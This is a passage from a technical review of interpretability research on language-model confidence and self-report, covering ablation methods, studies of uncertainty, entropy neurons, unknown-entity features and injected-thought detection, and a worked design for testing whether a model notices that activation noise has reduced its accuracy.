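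Brains can compensate too. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small groups of motion-sensitive neurons in two monkeys. As expected, strong suppression shifted both choices and confidence in the opposite direction from electrical stimulation. But the effects faded over tens of minutes in each session, and were small when the moving dots and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. The researchers suggest that other parts of the brain had adjusted how they used these neurons' signals. Bor and colleagues similarly suggest that the parietal cortex might briefly have taken over from the prefrontal cortex in their own study, which could explain their null result.

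A language model with fixed weights can't adapt over a session in this way unless earlier text in the conversation affects its later answers. Compensation within a single run has to come from the way later layers already respond to their inputs. It is easier to study than compensation in a brain because the researcher can record every layer and repeat the run exactly.

### Checks on an ablation result

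Before concluding that a component supports a model's reports about itself, a researcher should make at least four checks:

- Random components of equal size: ablate many other sets with the same number of components and similar-sized outputs, preferably in the same layers. If most of them disrupt confidence just as much, the effect may be due to damage in general. A researcher who searched for the component with the largest effect should apply the same search to the comparison sets, and test all of them on fresh questions.
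- Several replacement values: repeat the ablation with zeros, the mean, resampled outputs and the optimal constant. If the model becomes hesitant only with zeros, the replacement is probably misleading later layers. A loss of type 2 sensitivity with every method is better evidence that the model was using the component's information.
- First-order accuracy: measure how well the model answers the questions themselves, and compare the ablated model with an intact one at equal accuracy. The answers' logits need checking too, because an ablation can weaken the evidence for an answer without changing which answer the model gives.
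- Restoring the component's output: record the component's output in the intact model and put it back during a run in which that output is missing or disturbed. If confidence tracks errors again, the component's output is enough to restore the ability in that setting. Putting back its output from a different question is a useful control. If that works just as well, the model needed a normal-looking input from the component, not information about the particular answer.

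The restoration test is most informative when other components have been disturbed too. If a researcher ablates a single component and then restores its exact output, the model returns to its original state, which shows only that the procedure works. But if noise has disturbed many components, and restoring one makes the model's confidence reports accurate again without improving its answers, that component probably carries information the reports depend on. If the answers also improve, the component may only have restored evidence the model uses to answer.

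## What ablation has found about confidence and self-report in language models

A language model's stated confidence, its refusals to answer and its claims of an injected thought depend on parts of the model that researchers have found using ablation and related methods. None of the studies described here has found a component that only monitors the model's own processing. Most of the studies restore or exchange activations as well as removing them, which helps show what information a component carries.

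### Answers and uncertainty in the same layers

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce its uncertainty. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using five sets of mostly factual questions. To measure uncertainty, they had each model answer every training question 32 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the last layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

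The main method, causal tracing, compares three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the question normally. In the corrupted run, the researchers replace the input vectors for the subject's name with zeros, which removes the information identifying who or what the question is about. In the restored run, they keep the zeros but put back the clean hidden state at one token and one layer. If the right answer returns, the information needed to produce it passes through that point.

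If answers and uncertainty depend on the same points, restoring a point should repair both by the same proportion:

(m′ − m₀) / (m − m₀) = (p′ − p₀) / (p − p₀)

Here m is the probability the model gives to the first token of the right answer, and p is the probe's output. Plain letters mark the clean run, a subscript 0 marks the corrupted run, and a prime marks the restored run. Suppose corruption lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.8 to 0.2. If restoring one point raises p to 0.5, recovering half its loss, then under the rule m should also recover half its loss and reach 0.5. On a sample of 100 questions, the rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases.

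Teplica and colleagues also zeroed the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time. They predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed. This prediction explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy and did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. In a third experiment, they zeroed random groups of layers and estimated how much each layer contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of estimates were related in all but one case.

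Teplica and colleagues conclude that largely the same components handle both, and call this "uncertainty introspection". The overlap is only partial, since 33% leaves most of the variation unexplained. The comparison is also coarse, because an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and two separate circuits could share it. They acknowledge that zeroing some layers damages a model's ability to write coherent language, which could lower accuracy and disturb the probe for reasons unrelated to the question.

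Restoring a token sometimes moved the probability of the right answer and the probe's confidence in opposite directions. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" made the right answer, "Google", less probable but raised the probe's confidence. This was common when the answer appeared in the question.

If a model's answers and its uncertainty depend on the same components, that is evidence against a separate module that computes uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model monitors itself. If uncertainty just reflects the strength of the evidence for an answer, damaging that evidence will change both the answer and the uncertainty, as electrical stimulation changed both the monkeys' choices and their bets. A monitor that took its input from the answering components would produce the same overlap. Because the confidence was read by a probe rather than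 reported by the model, the experiment supports only the claim that these models have an internal state from which confidence can be read.

### Neurons that change how sharp the output is

A model's confidence in its next token can change while its choice of token stays the same. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* how entropy neurons in the last MLP layer cause this. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, LayerNorm rescales it to a standard size. An entropy neuron adds a large vector in a direction that hardly affects any logit directly. This lengthens the residual stream, so LayerNorm shrinks everything in it, including the parts that determine the logits.

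For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give three tokens probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If an entropy neuron halves the logits, the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the model is less certain but still ranks the tokens in the same order.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by mean ablation, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its scale held fixed. Ablating six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small affected the loss much less when the scale was fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also described token frequency neurons, which shift the model's output towards or away from the general frequency of each token.

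In one case study, researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text and then repeated them. Models become very confident when text repeats, and one entropy neuron limited this confidence. When the researchers stopped the neuron's activity from rising above its average before the repetition, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. Normally, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly less certain and reduces the loss on confident mistakes. Its activity dropped when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition, so here it was responding to repetition in the text.

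These neurons regulate confidence only in the sense that they change token probabilities. No later layer receives the output of the last MLP, so an entropy neuron can affect what the model later writes about its confidence only by changing which token it picks now, which will rarely happen if the model always picks the most probable token. The study shows that a network can adjust how concentrated its token probabilities are separately from how it ranks the tokens, but gives no evidence that the network assesses its answers. It also does not identify the computation that produces the signals these neurons act on.

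### Recognising a name and declining to answer

A model may decline to answer a question because it doesn't recognise the name in it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the features responsible using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

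Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". The features worked across all four types of entity. The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined nearly all of them. When they removed the feature's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, the model declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vectors had about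 twice the norm of the residual stream, so they may have pushed the model outside its natural range.

Declining to answer is a kind of report, and these results show that it depends on the model's internal state. But Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity direction also suppresses attention heads that retrieve facts about a name, so a steered model that declines a question about a famous player may be partly right that it can't answer. To check, a researcher could start the steered model's reply with "He was born in" and see whether the model still completes the sentence correctly.

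The experiment doesn't establish privileged access either, because an outsider can often guess from a name whether a model can recall facts about it. A better test would use names that appear often in training text but with few facts attached. If the known-entity feature responded to them, it would be tracking familiarity rather than knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models might have self-knowledge, but add that this kind may apply only to recalling facts.

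### Where stated confidence is formed and stored

A model could compute its confidence when asked for it, or compute it earlier and store the result. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so nothing at the line break indicates that a request for a rating will follow.

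They intervened at the line break and at the final colon, with the token just after the line break as a control:

| Intervention | Line break | Final colon | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector for high or low confidence | Rating moves as expected, most at layers 21–25 | Rating moves as expected, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Replace the answer with average activations, then restore one token | Partial recovery, most at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery, after layer 30 | No recovery |
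| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swap in the activation from another question | Rating moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same pattern, in later layers | No such shift |

Interventions at the line break had effects in earlier layers than interventions at the colon, as expected if the model stores its confidence and retrieves it later. The answer was already in the prompt, so the interventions could not change its accuracy, and the design avoids the performance confound that affects most perturbation experiments.

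Swapping activations is especially informative because it can test whether the line break holds more than a copy of the answer. The rating fell when the swapped activation came from a low-confidence question, but didn't fall in the same way when it came from another high-confidence question. This suggests that the line break does hold more, because a copy of any other answer should look wrong for the question, however confident the model had been in it.

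Blocking attention between particular tokens showed how the information travels. With a shorter prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control token. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, and did so in earlier layers. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct route from line break to colon had no effect, perhaps because the information could also pass through the instructions in between.

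Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38.0%. Interventions just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, did not affect the confidence rating. However, token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.75, predicted whether the answer was correct slightly better than stated confidence did.

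The experiments provide strong evidence that an internal state affects the model's report, and by what route. They don't show privileged access, because the activation at the line break is computed from the question and answer, and a second model reading the same text might judge the answer equally well.

### Detecting and correcting errors

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the same signal helps a model notice mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 quiz questions, judged whether each answer was right and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its d' was 1.67 and its criterion was −1.34, which indicates a strong bias towards judging its answers correct.

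The model's stated confidence predicted which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.737), but token probabilities did not (0.481). A probe at the line break did much better (0.958), although it read the activations before the model had received the instruction to check its answer. When the model changed a wrong answer, the probe also weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (0.614), which no combination of the model's visible outputs did. This effect remained after the researchers controlled for an estimate of whether the model knew the answer.

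They then tested how much the model's judgments depend on the line break and on the last token of the answer:

| Condition | d' for judging answers |
|---|---|
| Intact | 1.17 |
| Answer replaced with average activations | 0.09 |
| The same, with the line break restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| The same, with the last answer token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break ablated | within about 0.06 of intact, at any layer |
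| Last answer token ablated at layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Both ablated at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the line break recovers about 74% of the lost sensitivity, but ablating the line break has almost no effect while the last answer token is intact. The two positions apparently carry overlapping information, so ablating the line break alone does not reveal its role. The recovery is harder to interpret than the earlier swap experiment because restoring the line break might return a copy of the answer, which later layers then evaluate.

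Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a "second-order confidence architecture", a term from decision neuroscience meaning that confidence comes from a signal partly separate from the one that selected the answer. They argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors because it always rates its chosen answer highest. This argument holds for a choice between two answers, where the chosen one must have a probability of at least 50%. In an open-ended quiz, the most probable answer might have a probability of only 30%, and a first-order system could correctly conclude that the answer is probably wrong. The finding that token probabilities don't predict rejections is better evidence for a separate signal, although an average over tokens is a crude summary of how the model chose its answer.

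Even a separate signal wouldn't be enough to establish second-order monitoring, because it might mean "this answer fits the question", which is a judgment about the world and not about the model's own processing. Another of their experiments supports this reading. When shown wrong answers that it had not given, Gemma rejected them with a d' of 2.57 if they were plausible and 5.08 if they were unrelated to the question. The probe at the line break also predicted successful corrections to these answers, with AUROCs of 0.813 to 0.858. Some of the higher scores may reflect easier cases, but the mechanism clearly isn't limited to the model's own answers and looks like a general answer-checker that the model can also apply to itself.

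### How an injection weakens a default "no"

Claims about injected thoughts seem to depend on different components. Macar and colleagues injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37, then replaced the output of one later layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing whole attention layers made little difference.

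Macar and colleagues studied the MLPs using transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a large set of features, few of them active at once. They selected 200 "gate" features that most strongly promote the answer "no". These tend to be most active without an injection, and less active the further an injection pushes the activations in either direction. Many respond to words in or just before negative answers, whatever the question.

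Other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to things like interjections. The carriers suppress the gates, which weakens the default "no" and lets the model say it detects a thought.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Injection present, gates set to their activity without one | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
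| No injection, gates set to their activity with one | Detection rises to at most 25.1% |
| Injection present, carriers set to their activity without one | Activity of the main gate roughly doubles |
| Injection present, gates reset, reply begins with a claim to detect a thought | Correct naming falls from 57.7% to 46.2% |

The gates affect naming much less than detection, which supports the view that the two rely largely on separate mechanisms. Features that promote "yes" had no comparable effect on detection. Removing the top-ranked of the hundreds of thousands of carriers lowered detection only modestly, so the evidence seems to be spread widely. The main gate responded strongly to injection in the assistant version of Gemma and much more weakly in the base version, so the mechanism probably develops after pretraining.

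This is good evidence that the report depends on the internal state, and it partly explains how that state leads to the report. The circuit is more complicated than a check on the overall size of the activations, but it may still be responding to unusual activity of any kind. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, Gemma often mistook an obsessive prompt for an injection. Recording the gates while the model reads such a prompt would show whether prompts and injections act through the same circuit.

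The gates might also make "yes" less likely on any question whose usual answer is no. If so, suppressing them would produce the affirmative bias that other researchers have found. To test this, a researcher could set the gates to the activity they have under injection, ask the model whether the Earth is flat, and measure the change in logits as well as the answers.

### Changes in sensitivity and criterion

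In the same study, removing refusal-related directions from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. After the change, d' was 1.81 and the criterion was 0.55. The values before the change depend on the true false-alarm rate, which a count of zero doesn't reveal:

| True false-alarm rate before | d' before | Criterion before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.78 |
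| 0.12% | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| 0.01% | 2.48 | 2.48 |

In every row, the criterion fell sharply, so the model became much readier to say yes. Whether sensitivity changed is unclear because that depends on the original false-alarm rate. Sensitivity rose if that rate was 1%, stayed about the same if it was 0.12% and fell if it was 0.01%. Showing that the rate was below 0.12% would take about 2,500 control trials without a false alarm. Recording the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits on every trial and calculating an AUROC would be better, because an AUROC doesn't depend on the criterion.

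Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that they added to the model's activations on every trial. They trained it on examples covering 400 concepts, so that the model would report an injection when there was one and deny it otherwise. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. The share of trials in which the model both detected an injection and named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

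They say that the vector lowers the threshold for accurate self-report, but a lower threshold is unlikely to explain the whole result. A rise of 74.7 points means that detection began at 25.3% or less, and that the z value of the hit rate, as used in signal detection theory, rose by at least 2.29. If only the threshold had moved, and the evidence followed bell curves of equal width with and without injection, the z value of the false-alarm rate would have risen by the same amount. If the true false-alarm rate was 1% after training, it would then have been about 1 in 500,000 before training. If the evidence varied more under injection, the required shift would be even larger.

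The vector therefore probably made the model's reports more sensitive to injections. Because the vector was the same on every trial, it could not indicate whether an injection was present. That information must have come from the network's response to the injection, and the vector helped the information reach the answer. With the vector in place, the main gate mattered less and features in later layers mattered more. As with other trained detectors, the result is weak evidence about the ordinary model.

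### Separating reports from other uses of the same information

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) changed what Claude reported about a text without changing some of the other ways it used the same information. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. The J-space is their name for the part of an activation made up of a few of these directions, and it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

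In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question that followed. Asked to name the language, it answered "French". Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

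The researchers also ablated the ten most active J-space directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude did about as well as before at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the heaviest ablation. Some kinds of reasoning therefore depend on the J-space, just as reports do.

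In the same study, a small part of a concept vector mattered far more than the rest for naming an injected thought. Gurnee and colleagues injected a concept only into the user's message and began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. Claude named the right concept on most trials when they injected a J-space direction. When they split ordinary concept vectors in two, the J-space part worked nearly as well as that direction, though it carried only 6–7% of a vector's variation. The other part rarely led Claude to the correct name, even at several times the strength. Because the reply already claimed detection, the experiment doesn't test whether Claude could tell that anything had been injected.

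J-space ablation also changed how three Claude models described their own experience. They still wrote coherently, but in a more mechanical and detached way, while control perturbations of the same size had little effect. Their descriptions of the experience of a person opening an unexpected letter changed in the same way. The ablation had evidently affected descriptions of experience in general, so the result is not evidence of a mechanism for self-report.

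*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) compares the J-space with the human brain's global workspace, a proposed system that makes selected information available to many processes at once. The paper distinguishes this availability from self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself and uses it in reasoning. The Spanish experiment concerns availability, because the language of a passage is a fact about the text rather than about Claude. To study self-monitoring with the same method, a researcher could let Claude answer a question, swap the directions for "certain" and "unsure", and check whether its confidence ratings change while its answers stay the same.

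## A worked design: does a model know that noise has made it less accurate?

To test whether a model can tell that noise has made it less accurate, a researcher must combine two earlier approaches. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models about noise but not about the quality of their answers, and Kumaran and colleagues traced a model's confidence in its answers without making those answers worse. The design below is an illustration, and its accuracy figures are targets, not results.

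### The task and the six conditions

The model answers factual questions with two options, one of them right. It then either rates the chance that its answer is right, from 50% to 100%, or decides whether to pass the question to a teammate who is right 75% of the time.

| Condition | Questions | Noise in the activations | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | ordinary | none | 85% |
| Weak noise | ordinary | weak | 80% |
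| Medium noise | ordinary | medium | 70% |
| Strong noise | ordinary | strong | 60% |
| Visible noise | ordinary, with scrambled letters | none | 70% |
| Harder questions | more obscure facts | none | 70% |

The researcher adds Gaussian noise only at the tokens of the question and its options, and chooses the three noise strengths in a pilot run. The noise must damage the model's recall of ordinary facts but leave it at least 95% accurate on very easy questions, which serve as controls. If no strength does both, the model is unsuitable for this experiment.

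The last two conditions match the medium noise in accuracy. The visible noise also tests whether the model can express doubt at all. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, one model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 image conditions, including one where its accuracy was 0.22. If such a model stayed confident under activation noise, we couldn't tell from that whether it had access to the noise. The results may also depend on the kind of model. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a model that writes from left to right was less confident when it had to repair a garbled question, but a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several steps, was not.

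### Turning the noise off before asking

Noise that is still on when the model reads the request for a rating may directly push the rating up or down. It may also change how the model processes the request, a problem Ferrara calls probe-encoding perturbation. The researcher therefore stops adding noise at the end of the question, before the request.

The earlier noise alters nearly all the keys and values that the model has stored for the question. The model reuses them when it writes its answer and when it reads the line break after the answer, where Gemma seems to form its confidence. The rating therefore depends partly on altered information about the question, even though the model processes the request for a rating normally. *ActKV* (2026) gives some evidence that damaging stored keys and values can affect confidence. Discarding most of them lowered both a model's success rate and the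 confidence implied by its token probabilities.

Many programs process the whole conversation again at each turn, which would remove the noise and leave an intact model judging an answer it gave under noise. To prevent this, the researcher has to save the stored values and continue from them. Starting the rating and the teammate choice from the same saved state also ensures that both follow the same damage.

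### The observer and the control questions

The observer is a second copy of the model that sees only the question and the answer and predicts whether the answer is right. An intact copy would have an unfair advantage because it knows more than the noised model. Suppose the intact copy is right on 85% of the questions, the noised model is right on 70%, and both are right on 64%, which leaves 9% where both are wrong. If the intact copy approves every answer it would also have given, it approves 91% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.81. A noised model could monitor itself well and still score lower than the intact copy.

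The main observer should therefore also have medium noise, freshly drawn for each trial, even when the first copy is intact. It then has about as little knowledge as the noised model, and its own state doesn't indicate which trials had noise. The researcher should still report the intact observer's score, because a model that beats even this observer must be using information the text doesn't supply.

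The measured gap also depends on how much information the observer extracts from the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on hidden states predicted whether an unfinished answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. That was 0.243 higher than simple surface features achieved, but only 0.118 higher than a classifier that used the words of the text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests another comparison, with a probe on a different model's hidden states for the same question, which would show how much of the signal is available to any model given the question.

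Four sets of controls test for effects on the ratings that have nothing to do with accuracy:

- Very easy questions with noise: does confidence fall even where the noise does no harm?
- Coin tosses: the right rating is always 50%, so a rise would suggest that noise pushes ratings towards the middle of the scale.
- A reversed scale: the model rates the chance that it is wrong. A push towards low numbers would now look like higher confidence.
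- A second, clean question in the same prompt: does noise in one question lower confidence in the answer to another?

### What five accounts predict

Noise might change the ratings in five ways. It could shift the output in general, making some ratings more likely whatever the question. The model could keep the same criterion for each rating while its evidence becomes noisier. It could infer its accuracy from the visible text. It could detect an anomaly and lower its confidence whether or not the noise has done any harm. Or it could track its own noise and lower its confidence to the extent that the noise has made its answers less reliable.

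The table compares medium noise with the intact condition on the same questions. Type 2 sensitivity and the gap over the observer are calculated from the pooled trials of both conditions. "Baseline" is the level a fixed criterion would give.

| Account | Accuracy | Average confidence | Type 2 sensitivity | Gap over the observer | Confidence on very easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General output shift | falls | rises or falls | above baseline if ratings fall, below if they rise | same pattern | shifts too |
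| Fixed criterion | falls | rises if evidence is more variable, falls if it is weaker | baseline | baseline, above zero | changes little |
| Inference from visible text | falls | falls only if the wrong answers look implausible | about equal to the observer's | about zero | changes little |
| Anomaly detection | falls | falls | above baseline | above baseline | falls |
| Tracking one's own noise | falls | falls about as far as accuracy | highest | largest | changes little |

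The gap is above zero even with a fixed criterion, because the model's confidence draws on evidence from its own run that the observer can't see. A positive gap would therefore be evidence that the model has privileged access to the strength of that evidence, but not that it knows anything about the noise.

The earlier example of an observer watching dots shows why the pooled score needs the controls. The pooled AUROC was 0.67 for an observer with a fixed criterion and 0.75 for one who allowed for the noise. An observer who keeps the fixed criterion's ranking within each condition, but rates every noisy trial below every clean one, would score 0.71. This crude rule scores higher than the fixed criterion because noisy trials are less accurate on average. A higher pooled score would therefore support tracking only if the model also stayed confident on the very easy questions.

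A model that reports being less accurate under noise may well be inferring this from the text. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that corrupted input could be detected from a model's internal states, while the model's stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible.

### What the design cannot separate

If the noise mainly weakens the evidence, confidence can fall by about the same amount whether the model applies a fixed criterion or tracks its own accuracy. Comparing the noised model with an intact model on harder questions doesn't show which it is doing, because in both cases the noised model can be exactly as confident as an intact model that is equally inaccurate.

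Anomaly detection can also look like tracking of accuracy. A model might become less confident only when its state is unusual and the evidence for its answer is weak. Under noise, it would then stay confident on easy questions and hedge on difficult ones without estimating how much the noise had reduced its accuracy. Accurate confidence ratings, like other accurate reports, wouldn't be enough to show second-order monitoring.

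To narrow the possibilities, the researcher could use ablation to look for a component whose removal eliminates the extra doubt under noise but doesn't change confidence on the harder questions. Such a component would be responding to something about the noise, not just to weak evidence. If it were equally active when noise didn't reduce accuracy, it would look more like an anomaly detector.

Swapping activations would help locate the signal. The researcher could take the activation at the line break after a noised answer and put it into an intact run with the same question and answer. If confidence fell, the activation would carry information about the noised run that the text doesn't contain. Blocking attention from the rating request to the question would test whether the model also uses the disturbed question directly.

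### Measures to report together

The researcher should report accuracy, average confidence, calibration error, type 2 AUROC, the M-ratio, the gap over the observer, the opt-out rate and the share of unusable replies. They should report type 2 AUROC both within each condition and for the pooled trials.

A single score can mislead. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* tested Llama-3-8B on the same 3,000 questions at two levels of numerical precision. The M-ratio for arts questions was 0.606 at the lower precision and 1.542 at the higher one, which moved arts from last to first among four subjects. Yet arts had the highest type 2 AUROC of the four at both levels, 0.710 at the lower and 0.680 at the higher. The study attributes the reversal to dividing by d', which fell from 0.891 at the lower precision to 0.559 at the higher one. But that change alone would have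 raised the M-ratio only to 0.97. Meta-d' also rose, from 0.540 to 0.862, so the estimate of meta-d' may have been unstable too.

Opt-outs depend on both confidence and a threshold. To separate them, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first measured confidence without offering an opt-out, then fitted a curve that also allowed for question difficulty. Without the difficulty term, it is

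P(opt out) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence))

The threshold is the confidence at which the model is as likely to opt out as to answer, and it equals −β₀/β₁. With β₀ = 6 and β₁ = −8, it is 75%, which suits the teammate in this design. If noise raised β₀ to 6.8, the threshold would be 85%, and the model would opt out more often at the same confidence. Steering Gemma towards lower confidence made it opt out more, and steering it towards higher confidence made it opt out less, which is causal evidence that confidence affects opting out.

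Unusable replies matter because noise can make them more common. In one set of Ferrara's tests, 14.4% of replies were unusable after an intervention, compared with 11.1% without one. In the largest set, counting unusable replies as non-detections instead of dropping them changed d' from 0.004 to −0.122. Dropping them can therefore change whether a small effect looks positive or negative.

### How many trials

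For a proportion p measured in n independent trials, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 trials and an opt-out rate near 50%, this is 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such conditions has a standard error of 2.2 points, so an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 5 points only about 61% of the time. For 80% power with the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

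n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The six conditions together need about 9,400 trials, not counting the controls. Halving the difference to be detected would require four times as many.

Type 2 scores depend heavily on the number of errors. At 70% accuracy, 1,570 trials contain about 470 errors, and an AUROC near 0.66 would have a standard error of about 0.014. With 80% power, the smallest difference the experiment could detect between two separate conditions would be roughly 0.06.

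These figures assume independent trials. If the researcher asks 157 questions in ten wordings each, there are 1,570 trials but far less information. With a correlation of 0.3 between trials that share a question, the effective number is

1,570 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 424

It is better to use 1,570 different questions. Trials that share a prompt template can also be correlated, so each template should appear equally often in every condition.

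Using the same questions with and without noise can reduce the number of questions needed, because the researcher can compare each question with itself. If the two outcomes correlate at 0.5, about 785 questions are enough for that comparison. The harder questions aren't paired in this way, so they still need the full number. The analysis should resample whole questions, with all their trials, instead of individual trials.

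### How similar experiments came out

Ferrara's experiment shares several parts of this design, including unperturbed runs, random perturbations and a text-only observer. But Ferrara asked about changes to the computation, not whether the answers were right. Although the yes-or-no reports were at chance, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in its denials averaged 0.620 after an intervention and 0.858 without one. The lower confidence could reflect some sensitivity to the intervention, or the intervention could just have pushed the model towards lower numbers.

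Ferrara also tried removing the intervention before asking the question. Two models remained at chance, but they had only 12 and 10 complete pairs of trials, far too few to rule out a useful signal.

Two studies asked models about a more lasting kind of damage, reduced numerical precision. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, stored the weights of four models with 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16. The models could not reliably report this, even when shown text they had written in that condition. A probe identified the precision almost perfectly from internal states but was right just under 40% of the time from the text, where chance was 33%, so the text gave the models little to infer from. Reduced precision also affects how a model processes the question about it, a problem that noise experiments are meant to avoid by switching off the noise before asking.

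Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, asked Qwen3-1.7B which of nine number formats it was running in. The unmodified model was right 11.5% of the time, about chance. They then added a special token whose values round differently in each format and trained extra neurons to turn those differences into a report of the format. Accuracy rose to 99.9%. The modified model still had no information about how much each format harmed its answers, a problem they leave to later work.
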